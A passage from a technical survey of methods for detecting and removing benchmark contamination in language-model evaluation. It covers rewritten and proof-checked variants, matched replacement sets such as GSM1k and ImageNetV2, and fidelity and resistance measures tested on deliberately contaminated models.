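Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their analysis allows each template to have its own difficulty, so it compares every original with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, before correcting for the number of models tested.

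They also confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the original problems. They measured size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in a problem. For the baker problem, the sum is 3.5 with 6, 12 and 45, and 6.9 in the harder version with 47, 86 and 1,958. After they adjusted for this measure, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

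The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that it is weak at arithmetic. The size of the numbers explained little of the drops for Gemma 2 9B and the math model Mathstral, and Długosz and colleagues see no explanation except patterns learned in training. But both drops disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, so they can't rule out that the models are just very sensitive to format.

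Later studies have found that changing the numbers in a problem affects scores by different amounts. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reports that models remain sensitive to new numbers in GSM8K problems, but less so in datasets with shorter and more regular problems. It attributes much of this sensitivity to arithmetic errors, especially with larger numbers, although new numbers can also cause mistakes in method. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 1.3 points lower on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems than on the originals.

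### Edits that break the solution method

Larger numbers make a problem harder to calculate, but other small edits can make it a different problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers is an effective test for memorization but also changes a problem's mathematical constraints. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated edits that keep the original method working from edits that make it fail and require a harder one. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two new versions of each, one with each kind of edit. Both edits are as small as possible, and both change the answer.

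One original problem seats ten people around a table and chooses three at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In a version altered so that the original method fails, the three speak in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle of the three, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by treating it as the original problem and answering 1/12.

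| Model | Original problems | Same method works | Method breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The problems in the last column are harder by design, so the drop there does not measure score inflation. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to applying a memorized method. The rest were ordinary mistakes that an uncontaminated model could also make. An evaluator who wants scores comparable with the old ones therefore needs edits that preserve the original solution method.

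The study also shows that such edits can reduce or remove a model's advantage on problems it has probably seen. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training portion, which developers are free to use, and 115 from its test portion. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the training problems but only 5.2% of the test problems. After the edits that preserve the method, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B's advantage on the training problems shrank from 21 points to 9. The test problems don't seem to be harder, since o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on them than on the training problems.

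Changing the numbers in a template can accidentally make the original solution method impractical. For example, a solver can find the last digit of 3⁵ by multiplying it out to get 243. With 2006 as the exponent, that is no longer practical by hand, and the solver has to notice that the last digits repeat in a cycle of four (3, 9, 7, 1), which gives 9. A function would compute both answers correctly, so the change in what the question tests could go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues' annotators deliberately used large numbers this way to rule out brute-force solutions.

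### Variants written by a language model

Many questions have no numbers to vary and no function that computes the answer. For these, an evaluator can have a language model write the new question and its answer together. *Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes two strategies for doing this, in a method also known as Auto-Dataset.

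In mimicking, the model writes a new item similar to an existing one. Given the baker problem, it might write about a florist who puts 9 stems in each of 8 vases and gives away 31 stems. Ying and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to update parts of MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. A filter removed some of the new items, so they ran two or three rounds of generation to restore the original number of items.

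Extending changes the questions more than mimicking does. The model gets only a seed from the old items, such as a sports star's name, and writes questions about it at several cognitive levels. For example, it might write one question asking for a fact about the athlete and another requiring a comparison with someone else. Ying and colleagues used extending for sports, algorithms, algebra and physics, where mimicking had done little to reduce the effect of a leak. But extended questions are practically a new test on the same topic, so there is little reason to expect the same scores.

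Five computational linguistics researchers reviewed samples from both strategies and judged them reliable. Still, the model that generated the questions also generated the reference answers. If its answer to the florist problem is 43 stems when the correct answer is 41, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

### RePro: keeping only items with a proof

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, accept a new item only if a computer has checked a proof of its answer. The method uses Lean, the proof assistant described in the previous section, and works as follows:

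1. **Rewrite.** The model Qwen3-MAX changes the numbers, story, constraints or logical structure of a problem. Its instructions are to preserve the difficulty, the solution logic and the type of answer, and not to solve the problem.
2. **Screen.** The same model rejects problems that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
3. **Formalize.** A smaller model translates the problem into a Lean statement, which includes the proposed answer. The statement has to compile, and Qwen3-MAX has to judge three times in a row that it matches the problem.
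4. **Prove.** Another model gets up to three attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each one.
5. **Match the answer.** A model copies the answer from the proof without calculating anything. A second check confirms that this is the quantity the problem asks for, and not an intermediate result.

In one RePro example, the original problem asks for the price per page, in cents, of 2 notebooks that have 50 pages each and cost $5 in total. The new version has 4 sketchbooks with 80 sheets each for $16 in total. Lean confirms that 1,600 / 320 = 5, so the reference answer is right. But the original answer is also 5 cents. RePro, unlike MATH-Perturb, does not require the answer to change, so a model that links the two problems and repeats the memorized answer is marked correct.

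The proof guarantees that the answer follows from the Lean statement, but only a language model checks whether that statement matches the English problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore had people review 600 of the new items without seeing the proofs, and the reviewers found no errors.

Zhou and colleagues also generated items with three earlier methods and checked them using Lean and language models, with people helping in unclear cases. ITD, described in the previous section, rewrites only items that look leaked. Yield is the share of original items for which a method produced a new version.

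| Method | GSM8K: correct answers | GSM8K: yield | MATH: correct answers | MATH: yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 100% | 81.2% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 99.6% | 87.4% | 58.8% |
| RePro | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 59.2% |

Wrong reference answers in the new versions lower scores, and the drop can be mistaken for the removal of score inflation. Suppose an uncontaminated model solves 95% of the original MATH problems and would solve the same share of the new ones. If 20% of the new reference answers are wrong, its score falls to about 76%. An evaluator who trusted the answers would attribute the 19-point drop to memorization.

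VarBench did better than the other two earlier methods, probably because it computes answers with a function. Its errors included code that crashed and code that ran but returned the wrong number. It also produced a problem that begins "A week has 8 days", because the template treated the number of days in a week as a variable. These results come from Zhou and colleagues' own runs, so they may not apply to the released VarBench data, which people had corrected by hand.

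### What the proof requirement leaves out

RePro has perfect accuracy because it discards every item it can't prove. It discards few easy problems and many hard ones. It kept 92.2%, 75.8%, 73.9%, 57.1% and 33.7% of the MATH problems it tried at difficulty levels 1 to 5, respectively. It kept none of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition.

The resulting test is easier. Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems at each of five levels, and an uncontaminated model solves 95%, 90%, 85%, 75% and 55% of them, or 80% overall. At RePro's rates, about 665 of the 1,000 problems would survive, and the share from level 5 would fall from 20% to 10%. Even if every new version were exactly as hard as its original, the model would score 84% on the new test. A model whose original score was inflated by 4 points through contamination could therefore lose that inflation and show no drop.

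Zhou and colleagues avoided this imbalance by sampling until they had about 200 new problems at every level, and they compared each new problem with its original. However, problems within a level also differ, and the surviving level 5 problems are probably the ones that are easier to formalize and prove. The selection also depends on how RePro is run. With one proof attempt instead of three, the yield on MATH falls from 59% to 50%, and with a weaker rewriting model, the yield on GSM8K falls from 88% to 59%. Two evaluators who apply RePro to the same benchmark with different models would therefore get different sets of problems.

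On the paired MATH problems, many of the 13 open models scored lower on the new versions, especially the smaller ones. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21 points at level 1 and 12 at level 2. But some models improved, mostly at level 4. Zhou and colleagues read some of the problems behind these gains and found that the new wording was often clearer. In one original, two people agree to meet halfway between them, but one has misread the map. The task is to find the distance along one axis between "where they agreed to meet" and "where they should actually meet". The new version needs the same calculation, but it's easier to see what to calculate because these places are called the "originally planned meeting point" and the "correct meeting point".

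Zhou and colleagues then checked whether properties of the new problems might explain the drops. Changes in length, wording and the size of the numbers had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy (between −0.03 and 0.02). The length of the new solution correlated weakly with it (0.17), as did the length of the Lean proof (0.14), so some of the new problems may take more work to solve. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the drops show contamination, since they had no access to the models' training data.

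## Writing a matched replacement for a whole test set

Templates and rewrites start from the leaked items, so a model may still benefit from some of what it memorized. A matched replacement set contains only new items. Evaluators test models on both sets and treat any drop in score on the new set as inflation in the original score.

This only works if the new set has the same content, is equally hard for a model that has seen neither set, and has not leaked itself. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap into parts that amount to this:

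old score − new score = inflation + mismatch + sampling error

Inflation is how far the old score exceeds what the model would get on fresh items made by the original recipe. Mismatch is the change in accuracy caused by slight differences in the new recipe. Sampling error is the difference due to which items happened to end up in the new set. An evaluator sees only the gap between the old and new scores, which combines all three. Sampling error is easy to estimate. With about 1,200 items in each set and scores near 80%, gaps of up to 3 points can be chance. Mismatch can't be calculated this way, and the clearest warning about it comes from image recognition.

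### ImageNetV2: the same recipe, lower scores

ImageNet is a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had adapted to its particular test photos. They built a new test set by following the original process. They took candidate photos from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar upload period, then asked crowd workers to pick the ones that matched a label such as "goldfish". At least ten workers judged each photo, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team then chose 10,000 photos whose selection frequencies matched those of the original photos in each category.

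Scores fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photos, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error with 10,000 photos is about 1 point, too small to explain the drop. Adaptation to the old photos doesn't fit the pattern either, because later models lost slightly less than earlier ones despite more years of tuning on the same test. The ranking barely changed, and the scores closely followed a straight line: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 points. A model that scored 80% on the old photos would get about 69% on the new ones.

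Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. They built two more test sets from the same candidates to check how much the selection rule matters.

| Rule for choosing photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the photo | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

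All three sets contain correctly labeled photos, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. Even a replacement built by closely following the original procedure can differ from the original in difficulty by more than the score inflation it is meant to detect.

### How noisy matching makes a replacement harder

The top row is puzzling because the original photos had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

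A selection frequency based on ten workers is only an estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to having two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

The same problem can arise with test questions. Suppose that 80% of students can solve each question in a benchmark, and an evaluator picks its replacement from 100 equally easy questions and 300 hard ones that only 40% of students can solve. Five students try each candidate, and the evaluator keeps those that at least four of them solve. On average, about 74 easy questions and 26 hard ones pass. The students in the trial solved 87% of these 100 questions, so the new set looks easier than the original. But a fresh group would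 solve only about 70%, because the hard questions passed by luck. A model that had never seen either set could score 80% on the original and 70% on the replacement, and the evaluator would report the 10-point difference as inflation.

With 20 students per question and the same 80% cut-off, almost none of the hard questions would pass. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, n judgments per item produce a set in which a fraction n/(n + k) of the items resemble the original and the rest resemble the unfiltered candidates. The value of k depends on how much the candidates vary. If k is 4, 29% of the items resemble the unfiltered candidates after ten judgments per item, and 9% do after 40.

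The error makes the replacement test harder than the original only when the candidate items are harder than the original ones. If the candidates are easier, the replacement will be too easy, which hides inflation in the original scores. The same can happen when a panel of models, rather than students, is used to estimate difficulty.

To measure the effect in ImageNetV2, the researchers had 40 new workers judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 80.7% for the new photos and 85.2% for the originals, so the two sets no longer appeared to match. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that the accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect real adaptation or further mismatch. One possible source of mismatch is that the original photos had by then satisfied two groups of workers, years apart, while the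 new ones had satisfied only one.

Anyone writing a replacement test should measure its difficulty again after choosing the items, using people or models that were not involved in the choice.

### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI presented GSM1k, a matched replacement for GSM8K. Scale AI paid annotators to write it without any help from language models.

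An annotator saw three GSM8K problems with roughly the same number of solution steps and wrote a new problem that took that many steps. The new problem had to use only the four basic operations, have a positive whole number as its answer, and not paraphrase the examples. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the intended solution. The team dropped the problem if their answer differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed these checks and a final audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team discarded another 170 problems to match the answer sizes, leaving 1,205. The project cost about $180,000, or $150 per problem.

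Answer size can be read off exactly, so matching on it doesn't cause the coin problem. But it isn't difficulty, and neither is the number of steps, which Zhang and colleagues call a rough estimate. They therefore ran three further checks:

- **Telling the sets apart.** Annotators looked for the one GSM1k problem among five. They found it 21.8% of the time, and guessing gives 20%.
- **Human solving.** In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
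- **Old models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

These checks found no sign that GSM1k is harder, but they could easily have missed a difference of a few points. With 14 people, a difference of half a problem can be chance, and their scores depended on speed as much as accuracy. GPT-2's largest version solved under 1% of either set, so it would have scored about the same on a much harder one. Human results may also fail to show how hard a test is for models. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the models lost 3 to 15 points, but people did not find the new images noticeably harder.

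The table shows some results from the final version of the paper, in percent and percentage points. An earlier version reported drops of up to 13 points. The last column comes from a second run, in which the worked examples in the prompt were not from GSM8K and used a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
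| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Zhang and colleagues found that almost every Phi and Mistral model, of any size, scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with weaker signs of a drop in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. This contrast is better evidence than the human checks that the drops didn't come from GSM1k being harder, because a harder test should lower the scores of all models of similar ability. For example, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored similarly on GSM8K, but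 only the Llama model scored much lower on GSM1k.

Results for individual models are less reliable. By the published test statistics, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k with the standard prompt, and 12 did with the other prompt. Chance alone would produce only one or two per prompt, so some of the drops are real, but only five models did significantly worse with both prompts. Answer format explains some of the difference between prompts. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other, presumably because the grader marks a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong. With the standard prompt it scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and with the other it scored 6 points lower.

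If memorization caused the drops, models that memorized more of GSM8K should have larger drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigns to the text of the GSM8K test set, as the average log-probability per character. Its rank correlation with the drop was 0.36, a modest link with several exceptions. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were nearly the same (2.0 and 2.6 points). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the reasoning for GSM8K problems without their text.

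A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only that model from leaks. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them.

### Retro-Holdouts: testing whether two sets are interchangeable

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for a replacement test set in *Benchmark Inflation*. They call the replacement a retro-holdout, after the holdout sets that developers put aside before training, and accept it only if four statistical tests fail to distinguish it from the original.

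Haimes and colleagues built a matched replacement for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. TruthfulQA's makers had selected some of the questions, called adversarial, by keeping only those that a version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection, and Haimes and colleagues replaced only non-adversarial questions, from the category "Misconceptions". They based each new question on a randomly drawn original, with a similar topic and sentence structure, and wrote it without using language models.

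| What the test asks | How it works | Result | If the sets are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are they equally hard? | Three models from before TruthfulQA answer both sets | Differences of 1.3 ± 2.8, 1.2 ± 7.4 and 3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Can a classifier tell them apart? | BERT, a small language model, trains on four fifths of the questions and sorts the rest | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| Can people? | Participants look for the new question among three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
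| Are the meanings equally varied? | Average embedding similarity within each set, compared with random reshufflings of the two sets | p = 6.7% | Above 5% |

The new set passed all four tests. Twenty models then answered both sets, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new one. The drop was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Closed models' scores also fell clearly, unlike on GSM1k. This may be because a model can work out an arithmetic answer it hasn't memorized, while its answer to a question about a popular misconception depends mostly on its training data.

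However, a replacement can pass a test and still differ from the original. The difficulty test had error margins of up to 8 points, so it could have missed a mismatch about as large as Mistral 7B's drop. Old models' scores are also a poor measure of difficulty. Haimes and colleagues give the example of an elementary school pupil taking two math exams, one covering every school year and the other only the lower years and university. The pupil may score the same on both, although the exams are very different for anyone older. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the old models worked examples, a better prompt and several guesses per question.

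The procedure also calls for revising the questions until the set passes all the tests, and a set that passes after many attempts may have passed by luck. Score drops of 11 to 16 points are still hard to explain by luck, but the smaller drops are less certain.

Haimes and colleagues applied the same tests to 50 published GSM1k problems, which failed. BERT could distinguish them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, and their embeddings also differed. This evidence against GSM1k is weaker because some of the 50 problems may not be in it. Zhang and colleagues later corrected their published list, which had mistakenly included problems from a draft. A classifier can also separate two sets by something harmless, such as how often dollar signs occur, without either set being harder.

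Braun proposes a similar audit of the full set to check whether a classifier can tell GSM1k from GSM8K by superficial features alone. An accuracy near 50% would support the claim that the two sets are well matched.

### What the gap measures

Replacing a test item with a newly written one keeps a model from benefiting from anything it remembers about the original item, including the answer, which rewording would leave unchanged.

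Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much score inflation a reworded test can miss. They trained four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K problems and compared the results with those on problems that had not leaked. The models gained 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 on paraphrases they had never seen, so comparing the original with a rewrite would show only 6 points of the gain. A well-matched replacement set consists of problems that have not leaked, so comparing the original with it should show nearly all 25.

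Opoku and Banahene describe GSM1k as measuring a model's dependence on GSM8K's problem types, phrasing and answer sizes as well as on its items. A developer can produce a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores without leaking any test items, either by training on thousands of problems in the GSM8K style or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues mention both as possible causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that the GSM1k gaps do not separate contamination from all other explanations.

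The more closely a new test set matches the old one's style, the less it reveals a model's dependence on that style. If the match is perfect, specializing in the style helps a model equally on both sets, and any gap between its scores shows only what it learned about particular items. A looser match exposes the specialization, but the new set may also be harder for a clean model. A close match can also hide gains like those of Spiesberger and colleagues' contaminated models, which improved even on murder mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data.

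### After the new set is published

A replacement set works only while it is secret. Once models train on both sets, both scores can be inflated with no gap between them. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95%. Scale AI now offers the test set for download on Hugging Face as *gsm1k*. Even before the release, testing closed models meant sending them the questions, so the team held back a few problems that are not in GSM1k. Part of the TruthfulQA replacement has been online since January 2024, and Haimes and colleagues vouch for it only with models whose training data ends before then.

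Neither set can therefore give a trustworthy result for a current model without further checks, and nobody seems to have published a GSM1k comparison for the models of 2025 or 2026. Annual exams are the nearest substitute. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses questions from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Scores on the May 2025 exam were lower than on the 2019 to 2024 exams by 5.3 points for GPT-5, 4.7 for o3 and 4.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while open models stayed level or gained slightly. The paper interprets these results as a sign that leaks had only a modest effect. But the new exam has only 190 questions, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the examiners had no reason to match its difficulty to earlier years.

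A much larger drop may not mean the old scores were inflated either. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model solved 58.5% of the problems from past years of AIME but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025, which it could not have seen. The scores differed because its reasoning reached a conclusion less often, on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones. Every conclusion it reached on a new problem was correct. The study infers that the new problems were harder, not that the model had been reciting answers to the old ones. That is plausible, but having seen a problem might also help a model finish, and a comparison between exam years cannot rule this out.

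Benchmark makers can avoid the matching problem by writing all the items at once and randomly withholding some of them. The public and private parts then differ only by chance. Haimes and colleagues suggest comparing scores on the two parts regularly and retiring the benchmark once a significant gap appears, although they admit this is a lot of work for its makers.

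## Rewritten benchmarks tested on deliberately contaminated models

Researchers who deliberately contaminate a model know what it would have scored without the contamination, in total and on each item. They start with a model they believe is clean and record its result on every item as the uncontaminated baseline. They then train a copy on the benchmark and test both the original and the copy on the cleaned version.

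The tests of Clean-Eval and ITD worked roughly this way, but they compared only total scores. Sun and colleagues also object that earlier tests of this kind didn't check whether the starting model was clean. In their own experiment, they check this first and then compare results item by item.

### Fidelity and resistance on five items

Write R(M, D) for the list of marks that model M gets on benchmark D, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let D′ be the cleaned benchmark and M* a copy of M trained on the original items. H is the share of positions where two lists differ (the normalized Hamming distance). The two measures are:

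- Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))
- Contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M*, D′))

Fidelity compares the clean model's results on the original and cleaned tests, while resistance compares the clean and contaminated models' results on the cleaned test. Here is an invented example with five items.

| Model and test | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
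| Clean model, original test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Clean model, cleaned test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, cleaned test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Contaminated model, original test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The clean model's marks differ between the original and cleaned tests on items 2 and 4, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, even though its total score is the same on both. On the cleaned test, the two models' marks differ only on item 2, so resistance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. On the original test, they differ on items 3 and 4, so resistance without cleaning is 0.6.

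A fidelity of 0.6 can be only slightly better than chance. If a model solves 60% of the items on each of two unrelated tests, its marks would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the items by chance. Replacing a benchmark with something irrelevant would therefore still give a fidelity of about 0.5.

### Twenty strategies on ten models

Sun and colleagues ran three contamination detectors on 14 open models. The first was Min-K%, and the second tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order. The third tested whether a model can predict a hidden wrong answer option. Ten models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, passed all three tests. Detectors miss some contamination, so "clean" here means only that these three found none.

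The five benchmarks were MMLU (50 questions from each of 20 subjects), ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people, places and events. RepliQA came out in December 2024, too late for any of these models to have trained on it.

The researchers contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, meant to imitate an accident, they trained the model on three copies of every benchmark item mixed with 20,000 examples of general instruction data. For intensive contamination, meant to imitate a developer who cheats, they trained it on the benchmark alone, in three passes.

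GPT-4o then updated the items with 20 strategies. Sixteen keep the meaning: 11 single edits, such as typos, synonyms and translation, and five combinations of edits, including those used in Clean-Eval, ITD and MPA. The other four are Auto-Dataset's mimicking and three levels of its extending (recall, application and analysis). The researchers tried these four only on ARC and MMLU.

The table shows some of the MMLU results, averaged over the ten models.

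| Update to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Mimicking | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Analysis extension | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

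Without an update, the mild leak changed a model's result on 11.8% of the questions. With all of MPA's edits applied, it changed 9.9%, about 2 percentage points fewer. The same edits changed the clean models' results on 31.4% of the questions.

For individual questions, MPA recovered the clean results so poorly that leaving the contaminated benchmark alone would have been better. An evaluator wants the contaminated model's marks on the cleaned test to match the clean model's marks on the original. MPA changed 31.4% of the marks, and the leak then changed 9.9%. Even if all of that 9.9% changed back to their original values, at least 21.5% of the marks would still be wrong, compared with 11.8% if the evaluator had left MMLU alone. The errors may partly cancel in the total score.

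Analysis extension nearly removed the effect of the leak, mostly by changing what was being tested. One ARC question is about what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce when they react. The extended version is about how the products of this reaction compare with those of other acid-base reactions. Some new questions also had wrong answer keys. An expert rejected the answer that the language model had supplied for a question on the philosophical definition of "morally wrong".

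High resistance could also mean that the new questions are easy. If a clean model already gets nearly all of them right, training on the old ones can't change many of its marks. Fidelity and resistance alone don't distinguish an easy test from one that is protected against contamination.

In the published version of their study, Sun and colleagues conclude that "no existing strategy effectively balances fidelity and contamination resistance". They report that no meaning-preserving strategy significantly improved resistance on every benchmark compared with no update, and that the meaning-altering ones "sacrifice fidelity for resistance".

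No rewriting strategy significantly improved resistance on all benchmarks, but ITD and MPA did on some, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. On ARC there was often little to improve, since the mild leak raised the scores of two Qwen models by only 0.9 points each. An evaluator could still find a strategy that helps with a particular benchmark.

### The RepliQA exception

Under mild contamination, translating RepliQA raised resistance from 0.709 without an update to 0.966 in Chinese and 0.954 in French, while fidelity stayed at about 0.96 in both languages. Translating the questions into Chinese and back into English left resistance almost unchanged at 0.710, so the change of language itself seems to have blocked the memorized answers.

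But the high fidelity is almost guaranteed, because a clean model has little chance of answering questions about people who don't exist. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from the intensive leak, so it can't have got more than 7.1% of RepliQA right beforehand. A model that fails nearly every question in both English and Chinese gets nearly identical marks on the two tests, however the translation changed the questions.

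On GSM8K, where clean models do have measurable ability, translating the problems into Chinese lowered fidelity to 0.742 and left resistance almost unchanged (0.744, compared with 0.748 without an update). One likely reason resistance did not improve is that translation keeps an arithmetic problem's numbers and solution method the same.

Hou and colleagues found the same weakness in measures for a different remedy, which suppresses memorized responses while the model answers. If the clean model is weak, a method that makes the contaminated model fail every question looks accurate. On GSM8K, their clean Llama 2 model failed nearly a quarter of the questions on every attempt. They therefore group the questions by how likely the clean model is to solve them, average the errors within each group, and then average across the groups.

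Suppose a clean model always solves 5 of 100 questions and never solves the other 95. A botched rewrite that makes the model fail all 100 still has a fidelity of 0.95. With grouping, the error is 0% for the 95 questions and 100% for the 5, or 50% on average. Nobody has applied this correction to the RepliQA result, but it would give much more weight to the few questions that a clean model can answer.

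### Marks that flip for other reasons

Resistance counts every changed mark, including changes that have nothing to do with memorization. Some marks went from right to wrong after the mild leak, which memorizing the answers doesn't explain. The leak raised MMLU scores by an average of 6.9 points but changed 11.8% of the marks, so about 9.4% of the marks must have gone from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. On GSM8K, the average gain was 11.5 points and 25.2% of the marks changed, so 6.8% went from right to wrong.

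Part of this is the ordinary effect of more training. A run with the same instruction data but no leaked items would show how much, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a run. Without it, the resistance a perfect update could have reached on GSM8K is unknown, though it was probably well below 1.

Sampling a model's responses adds more noise. If a model solves an item 70% of the time, its marks on two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Comparing solve probabilities, as Hou and colleagues recommend, avoids this, but estimating them takes many responses per question (50 in one of their analyses). In Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model picks the most probable option, so repeating the test wouldn't change the marks, though a little extra training can still change the answer when the top options are almost equally probable.

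Fidelity has a similar problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how reliably models answer reworded questions, found that models sometimes get the original right and fail the paraphrase, but in many other cases do the reverse. A fidelity of 0.93 for synonyms may therefore reflect the models' instability as much as any fault in the rewording.

### How much of a leak survives a paraphrase

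In the GSM8K experiment mentioned in the previous section, Opoku and Banahene used four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and 200 problems, each with two paraphrases that keep the numbers, logic and answer. To contaminate each model, they trained it for three passes on 1,000 examples that included 100 of the problems, randomly chosen and in their original wording. The training data contained no paraphrases.

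The other 100 problems served as a control, because fine-tuning can change a model's general ability. In the first run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did considerable damage:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B, first run | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked problems, original wording | 46.0% | 61.0% | +15.0 |
| Leaked problems, paraphrases | 48.5% | 57.0% | +8.5 |
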